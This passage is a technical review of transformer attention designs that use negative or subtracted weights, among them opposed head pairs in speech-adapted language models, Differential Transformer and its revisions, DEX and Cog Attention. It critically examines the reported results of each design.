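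The approximation is loose. The median cosine between W₁vⱼ and W₂vⱼ was about −0.73 in Llama, −0.67 in Gemma and −0.79 in Ministral, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Given these medians and the fitted λ, if both heads give one position the same weight, the part along the first head's direction nearly vanishes, but the second head also adds a component at right angles to it. The sum is about 0.78 times as long as the first head's contribution in Llama, about 0.64 times as long in Ministral, and slightly longer in Gemma. It is unknown whether later layers use what remains.

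### How much sharper the pair is

To measure the effect of the subtraction, Fedorchenko and Alumäe defined sharpness, ρ, as the share of positive attention weight on speech embeddings that falls on the previously written word. They used a separate alignment program to determine which embeddings belong to that word.

| | Llama | Gemma | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| λ | 0.78–0.82 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.73–0.74 |
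| ρ, first head alone | 0.52–0.57 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.78–0.80 |
| ρ, pair | 0.64–0.67 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Word error rate (%), nothing blocked | 3.3–3.6 | 3.8–4.0 | 3.0–3.4 |
| First head blocked | 45–56 | 58–149 | 5.1–13.8 |
| Both heads blocked | 3.8–7.2 | 15–39 | 3.3–4.2 |

The ranges cover the three projectors. An error rate can exceed 100 per cent because inserted words count as errors. The pair is clearly sharper than its first head in Llama, moderately sharper in Gemma and barely sharper in Ministral.

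Because ρ ignores negative weights, it can overstate how completely the pair cancels irrelevant embeddings. Suppose the previous word covers two embeddings and four others are irrelevant. The first head gives 0.25 to each of the two and 0.1 to each of the four, so ρ is 0.56. If the second head gives them 0.05 and 0.1 respectively, and λ is 0.8, the effective weights are 0.21 and 0.02, and ρ rises to 0.84. If the second head instead gives each irrelevant embedding 0.15, their effective weights become −0.02 and ρ is 1, although the pair still subtracts 0.02 times each irrelevant value. Subtracting almost any flatter pattern would also raise ρ, and the study doesn't compare the second head's pattern with patterns from other heads.

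### Which head cancels which

Blocking the first head alone does far more harm than blocking both. Fedorchenko and Alumäe infer that the two act as a unit, because blocking one leaves the other's output uncancelled. But in Gemma and Ministral, blocking the second head left the error rate unchanged, when it should have done harm if that head mainly removed noise from the first. The results in these two models fit better with the first head offsetting a harmful output from the second.

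The selection rule may favour such pairs because it starts from the head whose blocking does the most damage. A head can qualify by offsetting a partner's harmful output, even if it supplies little useful information itself. In Llama and Ministral, recognition hardly depends on the pair, since blocking both heads does little damage. A blocked head also still produces output, because softmax moves its attention to the prompt and the transcript, so some of the damage may come from what it picks up there.

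A more direct test would remove only the overlap between the two patterns, by subtracting a small amount from the first head's weight at a position and 1/λ times that amount from the second head's weight at the same position. This leaves A₁ − λA₂ unchanged. If recognition also stayed the same, that would show that the overlapping attention cancels.

### The pairs predate the speech training

Speech training never changed the language models, so it could not have created the opposed output matrices. All three projectors for a given model also led to the same pair. Training on text found these weights, though that training included no speech. By contrast, *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) describes adding a subtraction to pretrained models through further training.

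The pairs' function in text is less clear, because Fedorchenko and Alumäe measured the subtraction only on speech. There, the projector determines the values the heads read and influences where they attend. Fedorchenko and Alumäe do not know how the pairs emerge during text training. The heads may cancel noise in ordinary text, or they may have another function there that happens to suit the repetitive speech embeddings.

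Other audio models also reuse heads that formed on text. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) used a written task to choose 100 heads in a text-only model, then forced the same heads in an audio model to attend to one of six speakers. The audio model described the intended speaker in 81 to 95 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 to 45 per cent for random heads. These heads track a speaker and need not oppose each other, so the result supports the idea that audio models inherit heads, but not that they inherit subtraction. Das also found that results from five random sets of heads could differ by 64 percentage points on the same model, so a single random set would be a poor control for the speech recogniser's pairs too.

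### Contribution weights

The search for speech pairs starts from opposition between two heads. *Contribution Weights* instead measures how far each token adds to or subtracts from an output, whichever heads are involved. Let uⱼ be the value vector at position j after the output matrix, Aⱼ its attention weight and o the head's whole output. The token's contribution weight is

cⱼ = Aⱼ (uⱼ · o) / |o|²

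A token's contribution weight is positive if the token pushes the head's output in its final direction, and negative if it pushes against that direction. The contribution weights always sum to one. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a value of 1 and 0.2 to a value of −1, its output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing each term by the output gives contribution weights of 1.33 and −0.33. One token can therefore cancel part of another's contribution within a single softmax head.

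For a whole layer, o is the sum of all the heads' outputs, and the contributions sum to one across all heads and positions. Strong cancellation makes the contributions very large in magnitude. In the earlier example of two heads reading values near 10, the output was 0.3, so the first head's contributions total 27 and the second's −26. If the heads cancelled completely, o would be zero and the measure would be undefined.

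The measure identifies important tokens better than attention does. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, deleting the values with the largest contributions harmed predictions more than deleting those with the most attention, and deleting the values with the smallest contributions did less harm than deleting those with the least attention. This test ranked tokens by the absolute size of their contributions, so it does not check whether the signs are correct. Direction clearly affects the size of a contribution, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in contributions from tokens after the first, and attention multiplied by the cosine with the output explained 83 per cent.

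### A first token that opposes the others

The first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 0.708 of the attention on average but contributed only 0.142 of the output. The paper gives the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be an error. The first token's short value vector explains part of the gap, as with the attention sinks described earlier. Its value vector also pointed slightly against those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found a similar geometry and also interpreted it as a learned subtraction.

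According to *Contribution Weights*, this opposition removes a drift that builds up as many small attention weights on ordinary tokens add along the direction their values share. The first token's contribution subtracts from that total. Fesser and colleagues instead describe sinks with near-zero values as a way for a head to do nothing. If that were the sink's only role, the head's output would shrink steadily as the sink took more attention. In the head that *Contribution Weights* plots, the output was shortest when the sink had somewhat less than all the attention, as expected if the sink partly cancels the other tokens' contributions.

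The sign of a token's contribution depends heavily on the direction in which it is measured, as an example with typical numbers shows. Let ordinary values have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other, and let the first token's value have length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If the first token receives 0.75 of the attention and many ordinary tokens share the rest, the ordinary tokens add 0.112 along their shared direction and the first token subtracts 0.067, which removes 60 per cent of the drift. Yet the first token's contribution weight, measured along the head's output, is +0.75, because most of that output is now the part of the first token's value at right angles to the shared direction.

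Setting the first token's value to zero in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B made the model's predictions worse, so the value is not just a placeholder. But this removes both the opposing and perpendicular parts of the value. Showing that the subtraction matters would require removing only the opposing part.

### Signs that change with the task

Researchers often choose the direction that favours a correct answer over a wrong one. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) used this contrast to sort heads in Pythia models into writers, which support the correct answer, and cancellers, which oppose it. When Pythia-410M had to infer a rule from four examples, removing the writers lowered the correct answer's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. But when the model had to give antonyms, removing the same cancellers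 lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so a head is a canceller only relative to a particular task.

A direction can also suggest an effect that later layers erase. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which one early head seemed to push its prediction towards "bottom" rather than "top" as the end of a sentence about a cupboard. The effect remained when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the sentence. Six heads in a later layer removed about 90 per cent of what it wrote. When the researchers hid the early head's output from these six, most of the erasure stopped, which confirmed that the six heads were responding to that output.

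Contribution weights would not show this cancellation, because they compare tokens only within one layer. The search used for the speech models could also miss it, even if all the heads were in the same layer. That search requires one head to be far more opposed than the rest, and here six heads contribute to the cancellation.

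## Differential Transformer: subtraction built into each head

No one designed the opposed pairs in the speech models, and their output matrices are only roughly opposite. Differential Transformer builds exact opposition into every head. The head computes two softmax attention maps, multiplies the second by a learned number λ, and subtracts the result from the first. Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research introduced the design in *Differential Transformer* (2024) to remove attention noise, and compared it to noise-cancelling headphones. In a conference presentation, Ye and colleagues attributed this noise partly to softmax weights all being positive.

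With this design, gradient descent no longer has to find two heads with opposite outputs. The model still has to learn what each map should attend to, because no term in the loss requires the second map to represent noise.

### Two maps and one set of values

Each head has two sets of queries and keys but only one set of values. Its output, before normalisation, is

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)) V

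where d is the length of each query vector. Both maps multiply the same values, so the formula that only approximates the speech pairs is exact here, and each row of effective weights sums to 1 − λ. The value vectors are twice as long as the queries. To keep the number of parameters the same, a layer therefore has half as many heads as in a standard transformer.

All the heads in a layer share one λ, which Ye and colleagues compute from four learned vectors and a constant:

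λ = exp(λ_q1 · λ_k1) − exp(λ_q2 · λ_k2) + λ_init

Differential Transformer uses this form so that λ learns at a similar pace to the other parameters. The exponentials roughly cancel at the start of training, so λ begins near λ_init. In layer l, λ_init is 0.8 − 0.6 exp(−0.3(l − 1)), which gives 0.2 in the first layer and 0.62 in the fifth, and approaches 0.8 in deep layers. The initial row sum therefore falls from 0.8 to about 0.2 with depth. The formula doesn't keep λ between 0 and 1. If λ became negative, the head would add the two maps.

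*Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, without the normalisation, differential attention is a special case of the older talking-heads attention. In talking-heads attention, a layer mixes its heads' attention maps using learned coefficients, which may be negative.

### A four-token example

Suppose a head needs token A, and tokens B, C and D are irrelevant. With λ = 0.8, the subtraction can work like this:

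| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Second map | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| First − 0.8 × second | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first map puts almost two thirds of its attention on irrelevant tokens, and the subtraction reduces this to zero. It also lowers the weight on A from 0.36 to 0.20, so A gains only relative to the other tokens, and a later step must restore the size of the head's output.

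If the two maps were identical, subtraction would shrink every weight to a fifth of its original value and leave the proportions unchanged, so the noise would not cancel. To cancel a token completely, the second map must give it 1/λ times as much weight as the first, or 1.25 times in this example. If the second map gives the token more than that, the token's effective weight is negative. With a uniform second map, which puts 0.25 on each token, the effective weights are 0.16, 0.12, −0.04 and −0.04.

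The subtraction reaches zero with small differences in attention scores. The largest score exceeds the smallest by only 0.81 in the first map and 0.69 in the second. For a single softmax map to put 99 per cent of its weight on one of four tokens, that token's score would have to be 5.7 higher than the others.

### Normalising the difference

After the subtraction, each head divides its output by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by 1 − λ_init. In the example, the head outputs 0.2 times A's value. If the entries of A's value have a root mean square of 1, the division makes the output five times larger. With λ_init = 0.8, the multiplication then brings it back to 0.2 times A's value. Ye and colleagues chose this factor to keep gradients about as large as in a standard transformer, so that the same training settings would work.

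Because each head's output is normalised, the overall size of its effective weights doesn't matter. Their sum still determines how much of the component shared by the tokens' value vectors the output contains, relative to the differences between tokens. Normalisation also prevents a head from producing a near-zero output by cancelling its two attention maps, because it scales up whatever small vector remains.

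### The first results

Ye and colleagues trained standard and differential models of five sizes, from 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters. According to the curves they fitted, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched a standard one with 11 billion. Each of these models was trained on only about 10 billion tokens, less than one per parameter for the largest, so the curves apply to an early stage of training. In a longer comparison at 3 billion parameters, the differential model needed 160 billion tokens to reach the loss that the standard model reached after 251 billion.

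The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. After training on 350 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter differential model averaged 56.2 per cent on seven tasks without worked examples, compared with 55.4 per cent for the standard transformer of the same size. With five examples, the averages were 58.0 and 56.4 per cent, respectively.

Retrieval improved much more. Ye and colleagues took a text of about 4,000 tokens, hid sentences in it that each assigned a number to a city, and asked for some of the numbers. Both models were perfect when there was only one such sentence. With six sentences and two cities to look up, the standard model scored 55 per cent and the differential model 85 per cent. When the answer came at the end of the text, the differential model gave 0.40 of its normalised attention to the answer and 0.01 to irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 in the standard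 model. If the 0.01 is a sum of signed weights, it could be small because positive and negative weights cancel, even if few individual weights are near zero.

The largest attention score in a sample of text was 38.8 in the differential model and 318 in the standard one. This fits the four-token example, in which subtraction removes irrelevant tokens without large score differences. Smaller extreme scores make a model easier to store at low precision. The differential model with 4-bit attention scores was about as accurate as the standard model with 6-bit scores.

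Tests on models with 1.4 billion parameters separated the subtraction from the other changes:

| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.087 |
| Standard, half as many heads, each twice as wide | 3.088 |
| The same, with each head normalised | 3.086 |
| Differential transformer | 3.062 |
| Differential, λ_init = 0.8 in every layer | 3.065 |
| Differential, λ_init = 0.5 in every layer | 3.066 |
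| Differential, without normalisation | 3.122 |

Most of the 0.025 improvement probably comes from the subtraction, since neither wider heads nor normalisation explains it. But when the subtraction was used without normalisation, training became unstable and the model ended up worse than the standard one. The second map also slowed training, with the 3-billion-parameter model processing 9 to 12 per cent fewer tokens per second.

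### Larger models and fewer noise heads

A few developers adopted the design in 2025. Motif Technologies chose it for a 2.6-billion-parameter model after testing several architectural changes (*Motif 2.6B Technical Report*, 2025). Microsoft used it in Phi4-mini-Flash, a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of this model outperformed an earlier Phi model on mathematics and science questions. But the new model also replaced much of the attention with other mechanisms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

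*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), also from Motif Technologies, argues that the original design devotes too many attention maps to noise, because half of them only subtract. It instead lets several signal heads share one noise head. The researchers trained models with about 0.9 billion parameters and 48 heads, and varied the split between signal and noise heads. With 36 signal heads and 12 noise heads, the average benchmark score rose from 36.8 to 37.1 compared with an equal split. With only 4 noise heads, it fell to 36.1. Splits of 32 to 16 and 40 to 8 were slightly worse than the equal split, so the small gain at 36 to 12 may be chance. The results suggest that a model can use far fewer noise heads than signal heads with little loss in performance.

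*Motif 3* (August 2026), from Motif Technologies, applies this idea to a much larger language model, with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token, trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Each attention layer has 64 signal heads and 16 noise heads. In controlled runs of models with about 10 billion parameters, its attention design reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2 per cent fewer tokens than multi-head latent attention, a widely used design that compresses the stored keys and values. Motif 3 also multiplies each head's output by a learned gate, so subtraction may not explain the whole reduction.

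### The 2026 revision

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) dropped the normalisation and changed how the model computes λ. In the paper's example, a head attends equally to n tokens whose values are uncorrelated and have a root mean square of 1, so their average has a root mean square of only 1/√n. For 8,192 tokens, normalisation therefore enlarges the average about 90 times. In large training runs, this caused very large gradients and numerical instability.

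In the new version, each token has its own λ for each head. The model computes λ from the token's residual stream vector, using a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. The row sum, 1 − λ, can therefore vary between queries, which a pair with fixed output matrices can't achieve without a null token. A head can also write almost nothing when its two maps agree and λ is close to 1. Motif 3 uses the same kind of λ. Its developers note that the model can then suppress the noise map but never reverse or amplify it, although an individual token's effective weight can still be negative.

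The new version also has twice as many query heads as a standard transformer, but the same number of keys and values. Each difference is between two heads that share keys and values. The speed of text generation depends mainly on how fast the hardware can load keys and values, so this version is about as fast as a standard model.

Ye and colleagues tested the Differential Transformer on models trained on trillions of tokens, including one with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. After a trillion tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than for standard transformers, and training had fewer spikes. The runs were still in progress when they published these figures. The difference in loss is about as large as in the 2024 test of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

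In other tests, subtracting heads that did not share keys and values made training unstable and raised the loss. This fits the algebra of signed weights, which requires shared values. Fixing λ at 1 or removing the sigmoid also raised the loss. A standard transformer with 1.5 times as many heads, which matched the new design's parameter count, still had a higher loss than the new design, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

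Ye and colleagues note that a standard transformer could learn the same subtraction if the output matrices of two heads became exact negatives. They assume this is hard in practice, because two separate sets of parameters would have to converge to opposite values. They did not test this assumption, and the earlier cases support it only in part. The small regression models did learn opposite output scales from random starts, but the pairs in the speech models are only roughly opposed. Even if training could find the subtraction, building it in lets two heads share one output matrix, which halves their output parameters.

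### What the two maps learn

The original models' weights were not public, so Kong and colleagues trained their own differential transformer with 0.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens. They compared each head's two maps by correlation, cosine distance and a measure of the difference between probability distributions. The maps were similar overall, but much less so on the 5 per cent of tokens that received the most attention in each sequence. The subtraction therefore removes much of what the maps share on unimportant tokens and keeps more of their differences on important ones, as the noise-removal account predicts.

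But a substantial share of tokens received negative final weights, and these grew in relative size in the higher layers. Kong and colleagues also found fewer weights close to zero than in a standard transformer, except in the lowest layers, and the absolute weights were more evenly spread over the tokens. The final weights therefore did not look like a map with the noise removed. Ye and colleagues had argued that subtraction promotes sparse attention, in which most weights are near zero. In their 2026 revision, they make the weaker claim that the design can reach the same sparsity as a standard model using smaller attention scores.

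These findings count against the simplest account, in which the second map only erases irrelevant tokens. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model uses negative weights to mark tokens as irrelevant or misleading. In an indirect-object sentence, the model gave a negative weight to John, the giver and therefore the wrong answer. In a sarcastic sentence, it gave negative weights to words not meant literally. These are selected examples, and an attention map alone does not show how a subtracted value changes the prediction.

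The head could still be removing noise from its output, even though few weights are near zero. With the uniform second map in the four-token example, the weights on the three irrelevant tokens are 0.12, −0.04 and −0.04, which sum to 0.04. If these tokens have similar value vectors, their contributions partly cancel and add only about 0.04 times that vector to the output. Researchers would have to measure the weighted values, not only the weights, to find out how much noise remains.

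### Less redundant heads

Many heads in a standard transformer attend to similar tokens. Kong and colleagues found that the heads' attention maps and outputs were less alike in the differential model, and that importance was spread more evenly across the heads in each layer. The differential model's fewer, wider heads did not seem to explain this on their own, since a standard model with half as many heads, each twice as wide, was not less redundant.

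Any subtraction would produce part of the difference between attention maps. For example, the rows (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) from two heads have a cosine similarity of 0.97. If each head subtracts 0.25 from every entry, which corresponds to a uniform second map with λ = 0.75, the similarity falls to 0.64, although each head still prefers the same token as before. The comparison of outputs is therefore better evidence that the heads do different work.

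### The loss surface and λ

Kong and colleagues also examined the curvature of the loss, using the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction, and having many of them can make early training harder. The differential model had far fewer negative eigenvalues than the standard one, as well as a lower training loss and steadier gradients. When they fixed λ instead of letting the model learn it, the model lost most of its advantage in curvature and trained less stably.

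The starting value of λ seems to matter much less than the ability to change it. In the 2024 tests, the loss was almost the same for all three choices of λ_init. The 2026 results differ slightly, since fixing λ at 1 raised the loss but left training about as stable as before. That version had no normalisation, so the effect of a fixed λ may depend on the rest of the design.

A small route-planning model provides some evidence that training keeps the subtraction even when λ is free to shrink. In *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (2026), each of eight heads had its own λ, which started at 0.5 and could not become negative. After 200 epochs, the values ranged from 0.22 to 1.04, with an average of 0.45. Most heads therefore subtracted a little less than at the start, and one subtracted about twice as much.

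Subtraction can also make a model more sensitive to small changes in its input. If a change shifts the first map's output by a vector g₁ and the second's by g₂, the head's output changes by g₁ − λg₂. With λ = 0.8, that is 0.2g₁ if the two vectors are equal and 1.8g₁ if they are opposite. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the vectors were frequently opposed in trained models, and that deliberately chosen small changes misled differential models more often. The study did not test natural changes, such as a different style of image.

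### DEX: a subtraction for pretrained models

A model needs the two maps from the start of training, so existing models can't simply adopt differential attention. Splitting a trained head in two would damage what it has learned, and duplicating it would be expensive. Kong and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called DEX, short for Differential Extension. It leaves the attention formula alone and subtracts a learned correction from the output of selected heads:

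O′ = O − λ O W_D

Here O is the softmax-weighted average of the head's values, and W_D is a new matrix. They justified working on the output by comparing their differential model with a standard one. The absolute values of the differential weights were more similar to ordinary softmax weights than the signed values were. This suggested that a pretrained model already contains useful information about which tokens matter.

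DEX's corrected output equals O(I − λW_D), where I is the identity matrix. The correction applies the same linear map to every attended position, so it does not create signed attention weights. Merging this map into the head's output matrix after training gives an ordinary softmax transformer. DEX therefore can't represent anything that a standard transformer can't, and its benefits must come from how the extra term affects training. Kong and colleagues found that the correction strengthened existing features in some heads and weakened them in others.

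### Why λ follows a schedule

A common way to add a component to a trained model is to start its strength at zero, so that it does no harm at first. For DEX, this would mean starting with λ = 0. But the gradient that reaches W_D is proportional to λ, so W_D would learn nothing until λ moved away from zero. Changing λ while W_D is untrained would also do little to reduce the loss, especially if the model already performs well. When Kong and colleagues tried starting λ at zero, the model did not use the correction.

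They therefore raise λ on a schedule. For the first T steps, with α = t/T at step t,

λ = α(1 − α)λ_init + αλ_learn

and after that λ equals λ_learn, a learned number that starts near zero. The first term forces the model to use the correction for a while. It rises from zero to a quarter of λ_init halfway through the schedule, or 0.2 if λ_init is 0.8, and then falls back to zero as the learned value takes over. This gives W_D time to become useful before the model can choose its own λ. In another run without the schedule, the start of training was unstable.

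The final scores depended more on which heads DEX corrected than on the schedule for λ. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, DEX averaged 64.2 per cent over eleven benchmarks when it changed the half of the heads with the most evenly spread attention. It averaged 61.9 per cent when it changed all the heads, and 63.8 per cent when it learned λ without the schedule.

### DEX against ordinary fine-tuning

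Kong and colleagues trained DEX on 887 million tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of the original training data. They updated only the new parameters and the key, value and output matrices. As controls, they used the same data for full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and for methods that train fewer parameters, such as LoRA, which learns a small correction to existing matrices.

DEX had the highest average on all five models, but much of its lead comes from one benchmark, WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points, with and without WSC:

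| Model | DEX, all 11 | Full fine-tuning, all 11 | DEX without WSC | Full fine-tuning without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3B | +4.0 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama 8B | +2.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 0.5B | +2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | +0.2 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Without WSC, DEX clearly outperforms full fine-tuning only on Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B. LoRA gains 1.9 points on Llama 3B, the same as DEX.

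Kong and colleagues attribute the WSC result to a better ability to rule out wrong referents, but DEX may simply have changed the model's default answer without improving its understanding of pronouns. On Llama 3B, the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5 per cent, while several of the fine-tuned models scored exactly 36.5. The scores 36.5 and 63.5 add up to 100, as they would if one model answered yes to every question in a yes-or-no test and another answered no.

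DEX has a clearer advantage in other tests. In three classification tasks with up to 2,000 examples in the prompt, Llama with DEX averaged 78.9, 67.0 and 66.3 per cent, while the best control scored 76.7, 64.8 and 65.9. Kong and colleagues also applied DEX to a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, which raised its average over six benchmarks by 3.1 points. Further fine-tuning on the same data raised it by 0.9. In retrieval from long texts, the original Llama 3B scored 66.9 per cent and the version with DEX scored 78.3, although the additional training on long sequences could account for part of the gain.

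In a small-scale comparison, DEX and differential attention had almost the same effect. The standard model averaged 42.4 per cent, the differential model 42.9, and the standard model with DEX 42.8. Many of the individual benchmark scores were close to guessing, and the differential model scored 6.5 points below the standard model on one benchmark and 5 points above it on another. The findings about negative weights and redundancy describe a model that was hardly better than the standard one, so they may not explain the larger gains that Ye and colleagues report.

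### Adding the maps instead

Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, question whether the maps need to be subtracted at all. They propose that each map specialises in a different aspect of the text, such as emotional words or the phrases that modify them, and that a model should combine these maps instead of cancelling one with another. Their Non-Differential Transformer computes

softmax(A₀) + λ₁ softmax(A₁) + λ₂ softmax(A₂) + …

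where each A is a matrix of attention scores. In the main version, every λ lies between 0 and 1. All the effective weights are then positive, so apart from its overall scale, such a head can only average, like a single softmax head.

Ghoshal and colleagues tested the idea on four sentiment tasks with models of 0.7 to 8.6 million parameters. They tried two, three or four maps, and four allowed ranges for λ, including two that permit negative values. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

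| | Film reviews (IMDB) | Short sentences (SST-2) | Yelp ratings | Financial tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 83.99 | 90.85 | 60.73 | 81.99 |
| Differential transformer | 84.20 | 91.53 | 60.50 | 82.33 |
| Two maps, λ from 0 to 1 | 85.56 | 91.74 | 60.36 | 80.90 |
| Two maps, λ from −1 to 1 | 85.33 | 91.83 | 60.23 | 82.66 |
| Best of the 12 versions | 85.56 | 91.85 | 60.82 | 83.33 |

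Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that adding the maps can work better than subtracting them, but they rely on comparing the best of twelve versions with a single differential model. The fairest comparison uses two added maps, since the differential model also has two. In that comparison, addition does better on two tasks and worse on the other two. Its largest lead, 1.36 points on film reviews, is too large to be explained by which 25,000 reviews were in the test set. But they report only one result for each version, so a different random start might change it. On the financial tweets, the best version's lead of one percentage point amounts to 12 of 1,194 tweets.

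The Yelp results even point towards subtraction. Only two of the twelve versions beat the differential transformer there. Both allowed λ to range from −1 to 1, but every λ they learned was negative, so they subtracted the additional maps.

However, the sign of λ may be weak evidence of what training favors. In the version with four maps and λ between −1 and 1, the first-layer values were −0.2000, −0.1604 and −0.1282 on film reviews, and −0.1996, −0.1599 and −0.1282 on financial tweets. Each value is about four fifths of the one before, and the values hardly differ between these two unrelated tasks. Ghoshal and colleagues compute λ partly from preset constants that depend on the map's position in the list, so these values have probably stayed close to their initial values. When λ had no limits and could take either sign, the learned values were positive on all four tasks.

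These experiments also leave out language modelling and retrieval from long texts, where Ye and colleagues found that subtraction helped. The closest test of additional positive maps in a large language model is their 2026 comparison of a differential transformer with a standard one that had 1.5 times as many heads. The standard transformer had a higher loss, but each of its heads had its own output matrix, so the comparison did not directly test Ghoshal and colleagues' formula.

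## Cog Attention: the sign comes from the query–key score

Cog Attention, designed by Lv and colleagues, can produce a negative weight from a single softmax map, whereas differential attention needs two. Each weight takes the sign of its query–key score, so a head subtracts the value vector of any token whose score is negative. Cog Attention adds no parameters to a standard transformer.

### One row of weights

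If a query has the scores s₁, s₂, … for the tokens it can attend to, the weight on token j is

wⱼ = sign(sⱼ) exp(|sⱼ|) / Σₖ exp(|sₖ|)

This is softmax applied to the absolute scores, with the original signs put back afterwards. For scores of 2, 1 and −2, the result looks like this beside ordinary softmax:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | −2 | | |
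| Softmax weight | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 1 | 1 |
| exp of absolute score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 17.50 | |
| Cog weight | 0.422 | 0.155 | −0.422 | 0.155 | 1 |

Softmax almost ignores the third token, while Cog Attention subtracts it as strongly as it adds the first. The absolute values of the weights must sum to one, but the weights themselves need not. Lv and colleagues chose this rule because dividing by the signed sum could mean dividing by zero, for example with scores of 2 and −2. They kept the exponential because attention patterns based on the raw scores were too flat and slowed training.

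A single Cog head can therefore do some of what required two softmax heads in the earlier example. With scores of 3, −3 and 0.1, its weights are 0.49, −0.49 and 0.03, close to the row (0.5, −0.5, 0) that an opposed pair produced. Its row sum can also vary from query to query, while the row sum of an opposed pair is fixed.

Unlike softmax weights, Cog weights can change when the same constant is added to every score. Adding 3 to all three scores in the table makes them all positive, and the Cog weights then equal the softmax weights. A token's weight also jumps when its score crosses zero. If the second token's score falls from 0.01 to −0.01 while the others stay at 2 and −2, its weight jumps from 0.064 to −0.064. To ignore a token, a head has to give it a score near zero and give other tokens scores far from zero.

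Like a softmax head, a Cog head cannot simply switch off, because the absolute weights always sum to one.

### Deleting one name without the other

Lv and colleagues argue that a head with signed weights can delete, copy and ignore different tokens in the same step. In a softmax head, the OV circuit sets one of these operations for all tokens. They illustrate the difference with an indirect-object prompt in which Christopher and David are at school and David gives someone a ring, so the right answer is Christopher.

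Suppose a softmax head lowers the logit of each name it attends to by 5 times the attention weight. If it gives David a weight of 0.6 and Christopher, the correct answer, 0.2, it lowers David's logit by 3 and Christopher's by 1. Christopher gains 2 logits relative to David, but his own logit also falls, which Lv and colleagues call "friendly fire". A Cog head with a copying OV circuit of the same strength could give David a weight of −0.6 and Christopher 0.2. This would lower David's logit by 3 and raise Christopher's by 1, so Christopher would gain 4 logits relative to David.

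However, a deleting head that uses softmax does not have to harm the right answer. It could move the 0.2 from Christopher to a token with a value near zero, and the relative gain would be 3. A single softmax head cannot supply the extra logit that comes from adding one name while subtracting the other.

To look for this behaviour in trained networks, Lv and colleagues trained a softmax model and a Cog model, each with 141 million parameters. In each model, they found the head that contributed most to the right answer on 100 such prompts. The softmax head attended mainly to David, and its OV circuit deleted what the head attended to, scoring −0.95 on the eigenvalue measure that runs from −1 for deletion to 1 for copying. The Cog head gave David negative weights and Christopher very small ones, and its OV circuit scored 0.78.

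This is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. Flipping the sign of a Cog head's query matrix flips the sign of all its attention weights, and also flipping the sign of its value matrix restores the original output. The trained Cog head is therefore equivalent to one that gives David positive weights and has an OV circuit that scores −0.78, much like the softmax head. Unlike a softmax head, a Cog head can give tokens in the same row weights of different signs, but this one deletes one name and mostly ignores the other, which a softmax head can also do.

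Lv and colleagues add that signed weights free the OV circuit to refine information instead of deleting it. By their reading of the eigenvalue measure, a refining circuit would score near 0, but the score of 0.78 is much closer to that of a copying circuit. They also compared each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name. The correlation was −0.21 for the softmax head and 0.13 for the Cog head. Both are weak, and with 100 prompts the uncertainty in each is about 0.1.

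### Representations that become too similar

The second claim concerns representational collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become more similar as they pass through the layers. One explanation is that information from early tokens reaches the final position by many routes, because later positions copy from those tokens in every layer. This information takes up much of the final vector, and the model can no longer distinguish texts that differ only slightly.

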